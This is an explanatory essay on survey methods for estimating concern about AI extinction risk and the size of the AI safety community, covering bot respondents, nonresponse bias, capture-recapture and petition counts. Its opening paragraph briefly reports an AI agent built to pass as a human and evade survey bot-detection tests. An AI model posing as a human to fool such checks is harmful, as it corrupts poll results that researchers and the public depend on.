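These samples are small, and Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people watched in person. A person at home might also fail by pasting in text from elsewhere, so a failure doesn't prove that a machine answered. The tests can also miss agents. One designer who knew all of the tests built an agent that avoided detection, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Such an agent would be of little use for making money, but the cost might not deter someone who wanted to change a poll's result.

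The companies that run panels argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, argued in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that an agent that gets through one survey must also pass the platform's own checks, which follow each account for months and compare its device and behaviour with those of other members. Cheating also earns little, because each person may have only one account and anyone caught loses their earnings. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, added that Westwood had not released the agent's code or shown that it could avoid detection on a working panel. One of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

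Prolific also paid for a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, in which Prolific's software flagged fewer than 1% as likely to come from a machine. The rate was about 16% among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and would not let outsiders test its software. Zhang and colleagues' study is stronger evidence because they published their materials and measured how often real people fail their tests. Its rates may be higher partly because the tests can flag people who paste text. Both studies found much higher rates on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms.

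The companies' point about money applies more strongly to probability panels. Kennedy calculated that someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could make $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. On Pew's panel, the same person would have one account and earn about $22. Westwood also thought that polls that recruit by random dialling or by address were probably immune.

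Fake respondents can't explain why estimates of how many people fear AI doom differ so much. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could change which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people, but those polls were nearly tied. To raise the share of respondents expressing fear from 27% to 73%, fake respondents who always expressed fear would have to make up 63% of the sample.

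People who get help from a chatbot may be a bigger problem for some estimates. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory both used Prolific when they asked people to name likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any. A chatbot would probably include AI in its answer. Some of the rise in the Observatory's figures since 2023 could therefore come from chatbots, though neither organisation has published a test of this. Recording whether people paste their answers would help show whether it does.

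### How nonresponse shifts an estimate

Surveys of AI researchers usually invite named people, so fraud is a smaller problem. Their main weakness is that most invitees don't answer. This doesn't bias the results if the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't, but people who worry about AI doom may be more eager to take a survey about AI.

Suppose an organisation invites 20,000 researchers, of whom 20% are worried. A quarter of the worried ones answer, and an eighth of the others:

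worried: 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 answers

not worried: 16,000 × 0.125 = 2,000 answers

If a survey with a 15% response rate finds that 33% of researchers are worried when the true figure is 20%, it is off by 13 points. The simple margin of error, 1.7 points, does not reflect that error. Weighting by age or country would help only if worry was linked to those characteristics.

In general, if a share *p* of the population is worried and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer, then:

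share of worried people among those who answer = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

| Worried people's chance of answering, relative to others | Result when the true share is 20% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% |
| Equally likely | 20% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 27% |
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| Four times as likely | 50% |

The formula does not include the overall response rate, so if the organisation doubled both groups' rates, to 50% and 25%, the result would still be 33%. Reminders and payments reduce the bias only if they raise the response rate proportionally more in the group that was less likely to answer.

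### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace led its surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and critics objected that only a small fraction of them had answered the question about extinction.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 survey, Grace replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. It also randomly assigns each person one of several versions of the extinction question. A version shown to a quarter of 738 people would have about 185 answers, which someone who didn't know the design could mistake for mass skipping. Random assignment doesn't bias the result, but it makes it less precise. With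 185 answers, the true median could lie between about the 43rd and 57th percentiles of the sample, a range that may include both 5% and 10% when many people choose those round numbers.

For its much larger 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. It received answers from 2,778 and reports a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is close to the usual definition of existential risk, and much broader than extinction alone.

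| Cause and time limit in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |

Kestin and Soares report 1,321 answers to the version about future AI advances with no time limit, with a mean of 16.2%, far above the median. The version about loss of control had a higher median, even though it covers fewer ways for the disaster to happen and so describes an outcome that cannot be more probable. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as it seems to in polls of the public. Answers also bunch at 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion could have moved the median from one to the other.

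Some researchers rejected the questions, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read them and refused to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. None of the three wordings in the table contains that assumption, but all three ask about a disaster without asking about benefits.

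Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that other busy senior people did the same. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts received some of its money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

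AI Impacts has good evidence that few people gave up partway. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the final question, and some version of each type of extinction question got an answer from at least 95%. These figures don't cover the roughly 17,000 people who never started, but AI Impacts points out that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on those who had thought about the subject more.

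Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to rule out. AI Impacts says that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which would be about 490 people. If all of them would have answered 0%, the median for everyone who looked would be the current 41st percentile. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even then the median might not fall by much.

Bias among people who never opened the survey could be larger, but it would have to be strong to overturn the result. Half of respondents gave 5% or more. If only 25% of all researchers would do so, they would have to be three times as likely to respond as everyone else. The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure were smaller, and would not all bias the result in the same direction. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and expected less extreme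 outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but their estimates of the risk were higher. Grace suggests offering a random group of researchers much more than $50, to see whether the extra people who respond are less worried.

### Smaller surveys and self-selected audiences

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 (10%) responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and people from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The people from the fellowship made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

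The safety researchers were far more worried than the others, but they were only 9% of respondents. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.13, and it would have been about 3.3 without the safety researchers. Field's way of recruiting therefore changed the overall average little, though nobody knows how the 979 people who didn't answer would have replied.

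In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. With 111 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, not counting any error from nonresponse.

The audience at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 shows how much difference self-selection can make. The organisers advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, using the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the talk. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. Some of the difference may be because Kestin and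 Soares told respondents to assume largely unimpeded development.

Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and opinion may have changed since 2024, but the difference is a reason not to treat an audience as a sample of its university.

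In a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, reportedly only about 3% of the AI researchers who took part raised existential risk unprompted. This does not contradict AI Impacts' results, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still mention misinformation or job losses first. The UCL survey was about 53% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, puts the UCL response rate at 4% and says that O'Donovan and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Nonresponse could have made the 3% figure too high or too low.

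## Estimating groups too small for an opinion poll

AI Impacts could use published papers to find researchers and invite them by name. Nobody has a comparable list of people in communities organised around AI risk, and there are too few of them for an ordinary poll to find. If they made up 0.1% of US adults, or about 270,000 people, a poll the size of Politico's, with 2,064 respondents, would include two of them on average. About one such poll in eight would include none.

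### How large a sample would have to be

Rearranging the formula for the margin of error gives the sample size a pollster needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here *e* is the margin of error the pollster will accept. Measuring a share of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points requires about 15,400 respondents (3.8416 × 0.000999 / 0.00000025). A design effect of 1.7, which is common in published polls, raises that to about 26,000.

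A margin of 0.05 percentage points around a result of 0.1% is a modest target, because the top of the range is three times the bottom. The result would also be based on about 15 people, too few to describe the group's age, politics or reasons for concern. The margin-of-error formula is only approximate for such small counts. A more exact calculation for 15 people gives a range of about 0.05% to 0.16%.

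To estimate the size of any rare group with a margin of error of half that size, a poll needs about 15 members of the group in its sample, so the sample must grow as the group shrinks. A community of 6,500 people, all American adults, would make up about 0.0024% of the adult population. A pollster would need about 640,000 respondents to measure it this precisely, or more than a million with the same design effect.

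Pollsters can reach some of these sample sizes by asking the same question in many polls and combining the answers. YouGov questioned 20,810 people for a single poll in April 2023. But a larger sample reduces only chance variation. When a group is rare, a bigger danger is that most people who say they belong to it actually don't.

### Correcting for false positives

Two rates describe how well a survey question identifies members of a group. Sensitivity is the share of real members whom it counts as members, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves out. The share a poll observes depends on both:

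observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a pollster questions 10,000 people, of whom ten belong to the group. With 90% sensitivity, the poll correctly counts nine of them. With 98% specificity, it also wrongly counts 2% of the other 9,990, or about 200 people. The poll therefore reports a share of 2.1%, about 21 times the true 0.1%, and only one in 23 of the people it counts belongs to the group. Acquiescence inflates estimates of rare beliefs in the same way.

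A pollster who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed share of 2.5%, 98% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the estimated true share is 0.005 / 0.88, or about 0.6%. If specificity is 97.5%, the numerator is zero, and false positives account for the entire 2.5%.

| Specificity | True share if the poll shows 2.5% and sensitivity is 90% |
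|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% |
| 99.5% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 0% |

For a rare group, sensitivity matters much less than specificity. At 98% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.5% to 0.9%. Misclassification distorts estimates of common views much less. With 98% specificity and 90% sensitivity, an observed 27% is corrected to 28%, because the false positives and the missed members nearly cancel out.

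The correction only works if the pollster knows the specificity to within a fraction of a point. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within a quarter of a point would take about 12,000 people known not to belong to the group. Specificity also varies with the source of respondents. In Pew's opt-in sample, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, so specificity on that question was about 90%. No correction could estimate the size of a 0.1% group from data like that.

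A cheaper approach is to add a trap question like those in Pew's study. This gives only a rough estimate of the real question's false-positive rate, since people may find one name more plausible or more flattering to recognise than another.

### Who had heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities faced this problem in April 2022, when it tried to find out how many Americans had heard of effective altruism. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many work on AI risk, though others focus on global poverty or animal welfare. The researchers recruited 6,130 people through Prolific and weighted the results to represent US adults.

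The researchers expected people to claim knowledge they didn't have, so they hid what the survey was about. Respondents saw effective altruism in a list with 19 unrelated terms and ticked those they had heard of. Anyone who ticked effective altruism then had to explain what it meant. The researchers coded the explanations by hand, using two standards. The permissive standard accepted explanations that were accurate but vague, such as finding the most effective way to help others. The stringent one required details that were hard to guess, such as using evidence to decide which donation or career does the most good, or a reference to the philosopher Peter Singer.

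The standard had to be permissive because some people who knew the movement would describe it loosely, but it also accepted people who had worked out the meaning from the words "effective" and "altruism". Some respondents gave a good definition but added that they had never heard of the term. Near the end of the survey, the researchers showed everyone a list of invented names and excluded the roughly 5% who claimed to recognise any of them.

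An estimated 6.7% of US adults had heard of effective altruism by a permissive standard and 2.6% by a stringent one. But the survey's list of terms also included "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that very few people could have come across. About 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to have heard of it, compared with 8.2% of those who met the permissive standard for effective altruism and 10.4% of those who met the stringent one.

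People who know about one philosophical movement are more likely to know other obscure terms, but the researchers thought 10.4% was too high for that explanation. They suspected that some respondents had looked up effective altruism before explaining it, which would produce the kind of detailed answer that met the stringent standard. Chatbots have made looking up answers even easier since 2022, so written explanations would be less reliable if a pollster repeated the survey.

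Removing everyone who ticked "gastronomic realism" would lower the permissive estimate by about 0.6 percentage points and the stringent one by about 0.25. This correction is probably too small, because a person who exaggerates may not tick every obscure term. If one exaggerator in four ticked it, and nobody who really knew the movement did, about 42% of the people who met the stringent standard were exaggerating. The stringent estimate would then fall from 2.6% to 1.5%, though the one-in-four rate is invented. Rethink Priorities itself suggested that the true figure might be around 2%.

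One reader of the results thought 0.1% was more realistic because the movement's online forum had only thousands of users. The researchers replied that this would mean one moderately engaged American for every 50 who had heard of the movement, and they expected a far smaller proportion to get involved. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of how many people were engaged, which could not be obtained from this survey.

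David Moss of Rethink Priorities later said that about 150 of the respondents plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and that no more than one to three of them seemed really engaged with it. If two of the 6,130 respondents were engaged, they would represent about 88,000 American adults, with a 95% range of roughly 11,000 to 320,000. Even that range assumes that Moss judged the two correctly from a few written answers, since the survey had not asked whether anyone belonged to the movement.

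### Scaling up from groups of known size

Researchers can also survey the community directly and then estimate what fraction of it took part. David Moss had done this earlier in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which analyzed an annual questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. The survey received about 2,500 responses, but the number of people who hadn't responded was unknown. Moss therefore took groups within the movement whose size was roughly known and checked how many of their members had responded.

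| Group | Estimated size | Took the survey | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of three organisations who answered a poll on a shared Slack workspace | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Users of the movement's online forum | 1,522 | 613 | 40% |
| Regular attendees of local groups | 2,124 | 907 | 43% |

The three rates are all close to 40%. In the survey, 926 people described themselves as considerably or highly engaged, meaning that they had, for example, attended a major conference, organised events or worked for one of the movement's organisations. If they were 40% of all such people, the total was 926 / 0.4, or about 2,315.

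Less engaged members were harder to count because they had less reason to take the survey and were less likely to see it. Moss also considered a broader group, adding people who had read or listened to several pieces about the movement and sometimes used its ideas when making decisions. The published figures imply that 733 of these moderately engaged people responded. The movement had about 4,800 active members in total if 30% of the moderately engaged responded, and about 9,600 if only 10% did. A model that allowed for this uncertainty gave an average of about 6,500 and a 90% range of roughly 4,500 to 10,000.

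The figure of 2,315 for highly engaged people is better supported, but the agreement between the three rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The Slack rate comes from 28 people and has a margin of error of about 18 points. People who answer a poll at work are also more likely to answer surveys. The forum figure counts accounts that viewed at least one post in the six months before May 2020, but the survey had closed months earlier. Local organisers may have rounded their attendance up, in which case the true rate for their groups was higher than 43%.

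All three benchmarks also consist of people who are easy to reach. Someone who gives away half their salary and thinks about the movement every day, but never visits the forum or a local group, was probably less than 40% likely to see the survey. If the rate for all highly engaged people was 30%, there were about 3,100 of them.

A different benchmark can double the estimate of the movement's size. Giving What We Can is an organisation whose members pledge to give a share of their income, usually at least 10%, to effective charities. Of its 4,400 members, 843 identified themselves in the 2018 survey. The researcher David Denkenberger pointed out that this is a response rate of only 19%. If 19% of the whole movement had responded, about 2,500 responses would mean a movement of about 13,000 people.

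Rethink Priorities rejected this benchmark because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the movement and may not identify with it. That is a sound objection to using the pledge to count active members. But the pledge may be the better guide to how many people the movement's ideas have influenced. Even 13,000 would be too low for that count, since more than 24,000 people donated in 2017 to GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the movement. The organiser David Nash counted only 500 to 2,000 people, because he included just those who attended several events a year or joined online discussions, and some staff of related organisations.

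These totals describe effective altruism before 2020, so they are out of date. They are also not a count of people who fear AI doom, since many members of the movement worked on other problems and it did not include many of the people who worried about AI.

### Capture-recapture

The benchmark method is a simple form of capture-recapture, which estimates a group's size from the overlap between two incomplete lists of its members. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter are marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

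For a community concerned about AI risk, the lists might be the attendees of a conference and the subscribers to a newsletter. Suppose the first has 1,000 names, the second has 800, and 200 people are on both. The first list includes a quarter of the people on the second, so it probably includes about a quarter of the community, which would have about 4,000 members. Statisticians usually prefer the Chapman formula, which makes a small adjustment because the simpler calculation tends to come out too high when the overlap is small:

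N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. The result is 1,001 × 801 / 201 − 1, or about 3,990. The lists contain 1,600 different people between them, so by the formula, about 2,390 more are on neither. The 95% range from chance alone is about 3,560 to 4,410, far narrower than a poll could give for a group of this size.

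That range is valid only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. In a real community, the people who attend conferences are also the ones who subscribe to newsletters, so the lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too low. In the invented community below, a tenth of the members are very active and the rest are quiet.

| | Members | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
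|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 175 |
| Quiet | 9,000 | 500 | 450 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Within each row, the lists are independent. For instance, half of the active members are on the first list, and half of the active members on the second list are also on the first. But the totals are the same as in the first example, so an analyst with only the totals could not tell the two cases apart. The formula again gives 3,990, although the community has 10,000 members.

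The analyst could get the right answer by recording how active each person is and making a separate estimate for each level of activity, but in practice people also differ in many ways that no list records. A third list helps too, because the analyst can check whether people on two of the lists are unusually likely to be on the third. The best lists to combine are ones that people join for different reasons, such as the donors to one organisation and the students on a university course.

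Other errors make the total too high. If some people use a work address for one list and a private address for the other, the analyst will miss some matches. Finding only 150 of the 200 shared names would raise the estimate from 3,990 to about 5,310. Using lists from different places also raises the estimate, since few people who attend meetings in London also attend them in San Francisco. Including people who don't belong, such as journalists who subscribe to a newsletter to write about it, raises it too.

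The benchmarks from the survey of effective altruists show how much the estimate depends on the choice of lists. The survey had roughly 2,500 respondents, and 613 of them were also among the 1,522 forum users. The Chapman formula gives about 6,200 from these two lists, and about 13,000 if people who took the pledge replace the forum users. The first figure is biased down because forum users were especially likely to see the survey, and the second is biased up because some people pledged and then drifted away. The true number could lie between the two, but this is not guaranteed because the figures count slightly different groups.

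### Network scale-up

Another way to measure a small group is to ask a general sample how many members they know. Anthropologists devised this method, network scale-up, to estimate how many people had died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. It works because each respondent provides information about hundreds of other people. The basic formula is:

size of group = (members known / all acquaintances) × size of population

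Suppose a pollster asks 2,000 US adults how many people they know who work on AI risk or volunteer for a campaign about it. The respondents know 600 adults each on average, or 1.2 million in total, and report 120 such people. That is 0.01% of their acquaintances, which gives an estimate of 27,000 people among 270 million US adults. A poll that instead asked 2,000 adults whether they belonged to the group themselves would have only about a one in five chance of finding any members.

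Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate the number from groups of known size. If 1% of adults have a first name on a certain list, and a respondent knows six people with those names, the respondent probably knows about 600 people. Researchers have to define "know" precisely, for instance as having been in contact in the past two years, and use the same definition for every question.

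The method's largest error for this subject comes from people often not knowing what their acquaintances believe or do. If only 30% of a member's acquaintances know about their involvement, the 120 reports should have been 400, and the group has 90,000 members. People are more likely to know that an acquaintance works in AI safety than that the acquaintance privately fears AI doom, so network scale-up is much better suited to counting workers and activists than believers.

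False reports, by contrast, raise the total. A respondent may count a friend who works on AI but not on its risks, or who once shared an article about rogue robots. If one respondent in ten wrongly names one person, that adds 200 false reports to the 120 true ones and raises the estimate from 27,000 to 72,000. Specificity matters as much here as in an ordinary poll, but is harder to check because the pollster never interviews the people being counted.

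Members may also know more people than average. If they had 900 acquaintances each instead of 600, respondents would report them 1.5 times as often as they would people with average networks, and the estimate of 27,000 should fall to 18,000. Members also tend to know one another and live in a few cities, so the reports may come from only a few respondents. If 12 respondents supplied all 120 reports, the sampling error would be closer to that of a count of 12 than a count of 120. The margin of error would then be around 15,000 people in each direction instead of about 5,000.

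Researchers can estimate some of these corrections by asking known members how many people they know and how many of those people know about their involvement. But the members who are easiest to find are usually the most open about it, so the interviews are likely to overstate how visible other members are.

### How many people work on the risk

People who work on AI risk professionally are the easiest part of the community to count because their employers often list them online, but estimates of their number still differ severalfold. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to about 400 and explained the calculation in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*. The estimate was in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spent half their time on the subject counted as one.

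The estimate covered only direct work on existential risk from AI. It included technical research, strategy, governance and advocacy, but left out people who were still training and work on other harms that might happen to help. It combined three earlier sources, each of which produced its own average:

| Source | Technical safety | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 | 151 |
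| An estimate by Gavin Leech, adjusted, including academics | 580 | 100 |
| An estimate by Stephen McAleese, adjusted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and one unusually high figure affects it less than it would an ordinary average. The two means add up to 419, or about 400 after rounding, with a published 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but the 90% range for that estimate was 2 to 2,357, so wide that it is almost uninformative.

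All three sources rely largely on lists of known organisations, so they are not independent and would miss many of the same people. 80,000 Hours said it had spent about two days on its estimate, and it attributed the rise from 300 to 400 to a better method rather than to new recruits. The estimate was meant to show that few people worked on the problem, and either figure supports that conclusion.

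McAleese's own total for 2022 was also about 400. He updated it in 2025 and found about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. This is the newest count of the whole field to publish figures for each organisation, and several readers checked them. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, estimated that the center had 18 technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list included Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

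McAleese's count for AI companies may be further off. It lists 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at the same three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 25, and two or three were at xAI.

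Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. But Mentat notes that Olson's count doesn't define "safety", which at an AI company can include preventing fraud or protecting children. Some of the additional people probably work on problems unrelated to extinction, and some may have joined after McAleese finished counting.

80,000 Hours now gives a higher figure. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), Zershaaneh Qureshi estimated that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi called the count of 1,100 a probable underestimate because it covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The new estimate is the most recent for the whole field, but the article includes no calculation that a reader could check.

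A tracker of AI safety papers provides some independent evidence that counting organisations misses many researchers. It found 954 papers for 2026, of which only 150 had a known safety organisation or specialist funder behind them, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Most of the people who wrote the other 804 papers would not appear in a list like McAleese's. However, many of them may write about safety only occasionally, and the tracker may also count work on present-day faults in chatbots.

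The jump from 400 to a few thousand doesn't measure the field's growth, because 80,000 Hours counted full-time equivalents working directly on existential risk in 2022, but people focused on a wider set of risks in 2026. Based on McAleese's two totals, which are more comparable, the field seems to have nearly tripled in three years, though part of that rise may come from a more thorough search.

A newer count may settle some of these questions. In spring 2026 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid for a survey of staff numbers and spending at every organisation in the field. The contractor who gathered the data expected MATS to publish the results later that year, and described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). Because funders often become advisers to the groups they support, one person was listed in senior positions at four organisations and would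 be counted four times if the staff lists were added up. Independent contractors appeared on no list. Many websites were left over from abandoned weekend projects.

Organisations that work on several problems were harder still to count. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort to AI risk. If it had 20 staff, someone counting the people who work on AI risk could reasonably include all 20, two to five, or none. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* predicts that such cases will become far more common as AI safety becomes a mainstream concern.

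Including trainees may change the estimate more than any of these errors. AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026. The rule 80,000 Hours used in 2022 would exclude them until they began working directly on the problem. Adding them all to McAleese's 1,100 would give more than 3,000.

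## Reading membership figures, signatures and social media

Employers and fellowships keep lists of the people who work or train in AI safety. Volunteers and sympathisers often don't appear on these lists, but many join groups, sign petitions or write posts online. Campaign groups publish totals of these actions, and journalists sometimes quote the totals as numbers of supporters. But one person can act several times, or for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction.

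| Count | What one unit is | Who it misses | What inflates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum accounts | A registration | People who read without registering | Abandoned and duplicate accounts |
| Active users | An account that visited or posted in a set period | Readers who don't log in | People who visit to argue or keep watch |
| Group members | Someone who joined and hasn't left | Active people who avoid the platform | Lapsed members and onlookers |
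| Followers | An account that chose to see someone's posts | People who see the posts when friends share them | Automated accounts, critics and journalists |
| Newsletter subscribers | An email address | People who read on the website | Addresses whose owners never open the emails |
| Petition signatures | A completed form | People who agree but never saw the petition | Duplicates and people with other motives |
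| Messages to lawmakers | A message sent | People who write without the group's tool | Repeat senders |
| Event attendance | A person present | Supporters who live far away | Passers-by and supporters of allied causes |
| Posts about AI doom | A published post | Silent readers | Prolific writers, automated accounts, jokes and quotations |

Most published totals come from the groups themselves. In a November roundup of campaign groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) warned that most of the groups had written their own entries and that nobody had independently verified the claims.

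### Members and subscribers

The Effective Altruism group on Facebook had 17,571 members on 23 November 2019, according to an answer to EdoArad's *What is the size of the EA community?* (2019) on the movement's forum. Rethink Priorities estimated from survey data that the movement had 6,500 active members at about the same time, including 2,315 who were highly engaged. Even if every active member had joined the Facebook group, they would have made up only 37% of it, and the highly engaged members 13%.

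Joining took a click or two, and people who lost interest had little reason to leave. Others probably joined to watch or object, and a few may have had two accounts. All of this inflates the total, though it also leaves out active members who avoided Facebook, so the true share of active people in the group was probably below 37%.

The ratio of 2.7 doesn't apply to other groups. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, lists more than 2,000 members on the chat platform Discord and more than 100 volunteers. That is about 20 members for each volunteer, although volunteering is a stricter test than being active. Both numbers are undated milestones, so the current figures may be much higher. PauseAI says that in mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer and its French branch had more than 100 paying members. PauseAI US is a separate organisation,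 so a figure for "PauseAI" may leave out most American supporters.

Email lists also contain many inactive people. The non-profit ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 addresses, about a quarter of them British, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists. If each email came from a different person, about one British subscriber in five had written. The true share is probably lower, because people who write once often write again.

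LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, lets anyone read without an account, so a count of its accounts misses people who only read. It also includes people who registered years ago and never returned. Votes from established users carry more weight, and votes against a post lower its score, so scores don't measure how many people voted. The roundup by Gates had a score of 52 and no comments soon after it appeared, but those figures are a poor guide to how many people had read it.

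Follower counts are an even less reliable measure of support. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge calling for a global slowdown of AI, advertises the backing of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Someone who subscribes to three of these creators counts three times, and most subscribers may never have heard of the pledge.

### Signatures

The best-known petition is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. At one point its website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

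The Future of Life Institute says it checks every signature it publishes on its open letters. Signers must confirm an email address, software filters out spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews the result. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the signer directly or the signer has made a public declaration. These checks should catch most automated entries and people who sign twice with the same details, but probably not someone who uses two addresses and two names. plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, noted that Ekō's form seemed to involve less checking. Even if all 5,000 of its signatures were invalid, removing them would lower the total by only 7%.

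An undated list of open letters on the institute's website gives the same statement 134,015 signatures, 88% more than 71,390. The higher count is probably the later one, because the list includes a declaration from March 2026. The lower count is much closer to the more than 50,000 signatures that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported soon after the statement's launch in October 2025. Anyone quoting either number should say where and when they found it.

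A signature is also weak evidence of why someone signed. The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, so a signer may mainly be worried about jobs. Conversely, someone with a high p(doom) may refuse to sign because they think a prohibition would fail.

Adding petitions together counts some people more than once, since one person can sign several with similar demands. *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, on Change.org, makes much the same demand as the institute's statement, as does Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, which had 645 signers. The word "signer" can also mislead. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* (2026) asks visitors to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a warning about extinction has made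 them more worried. The page reported 122 "signers", apparently including anyone who answered "no".

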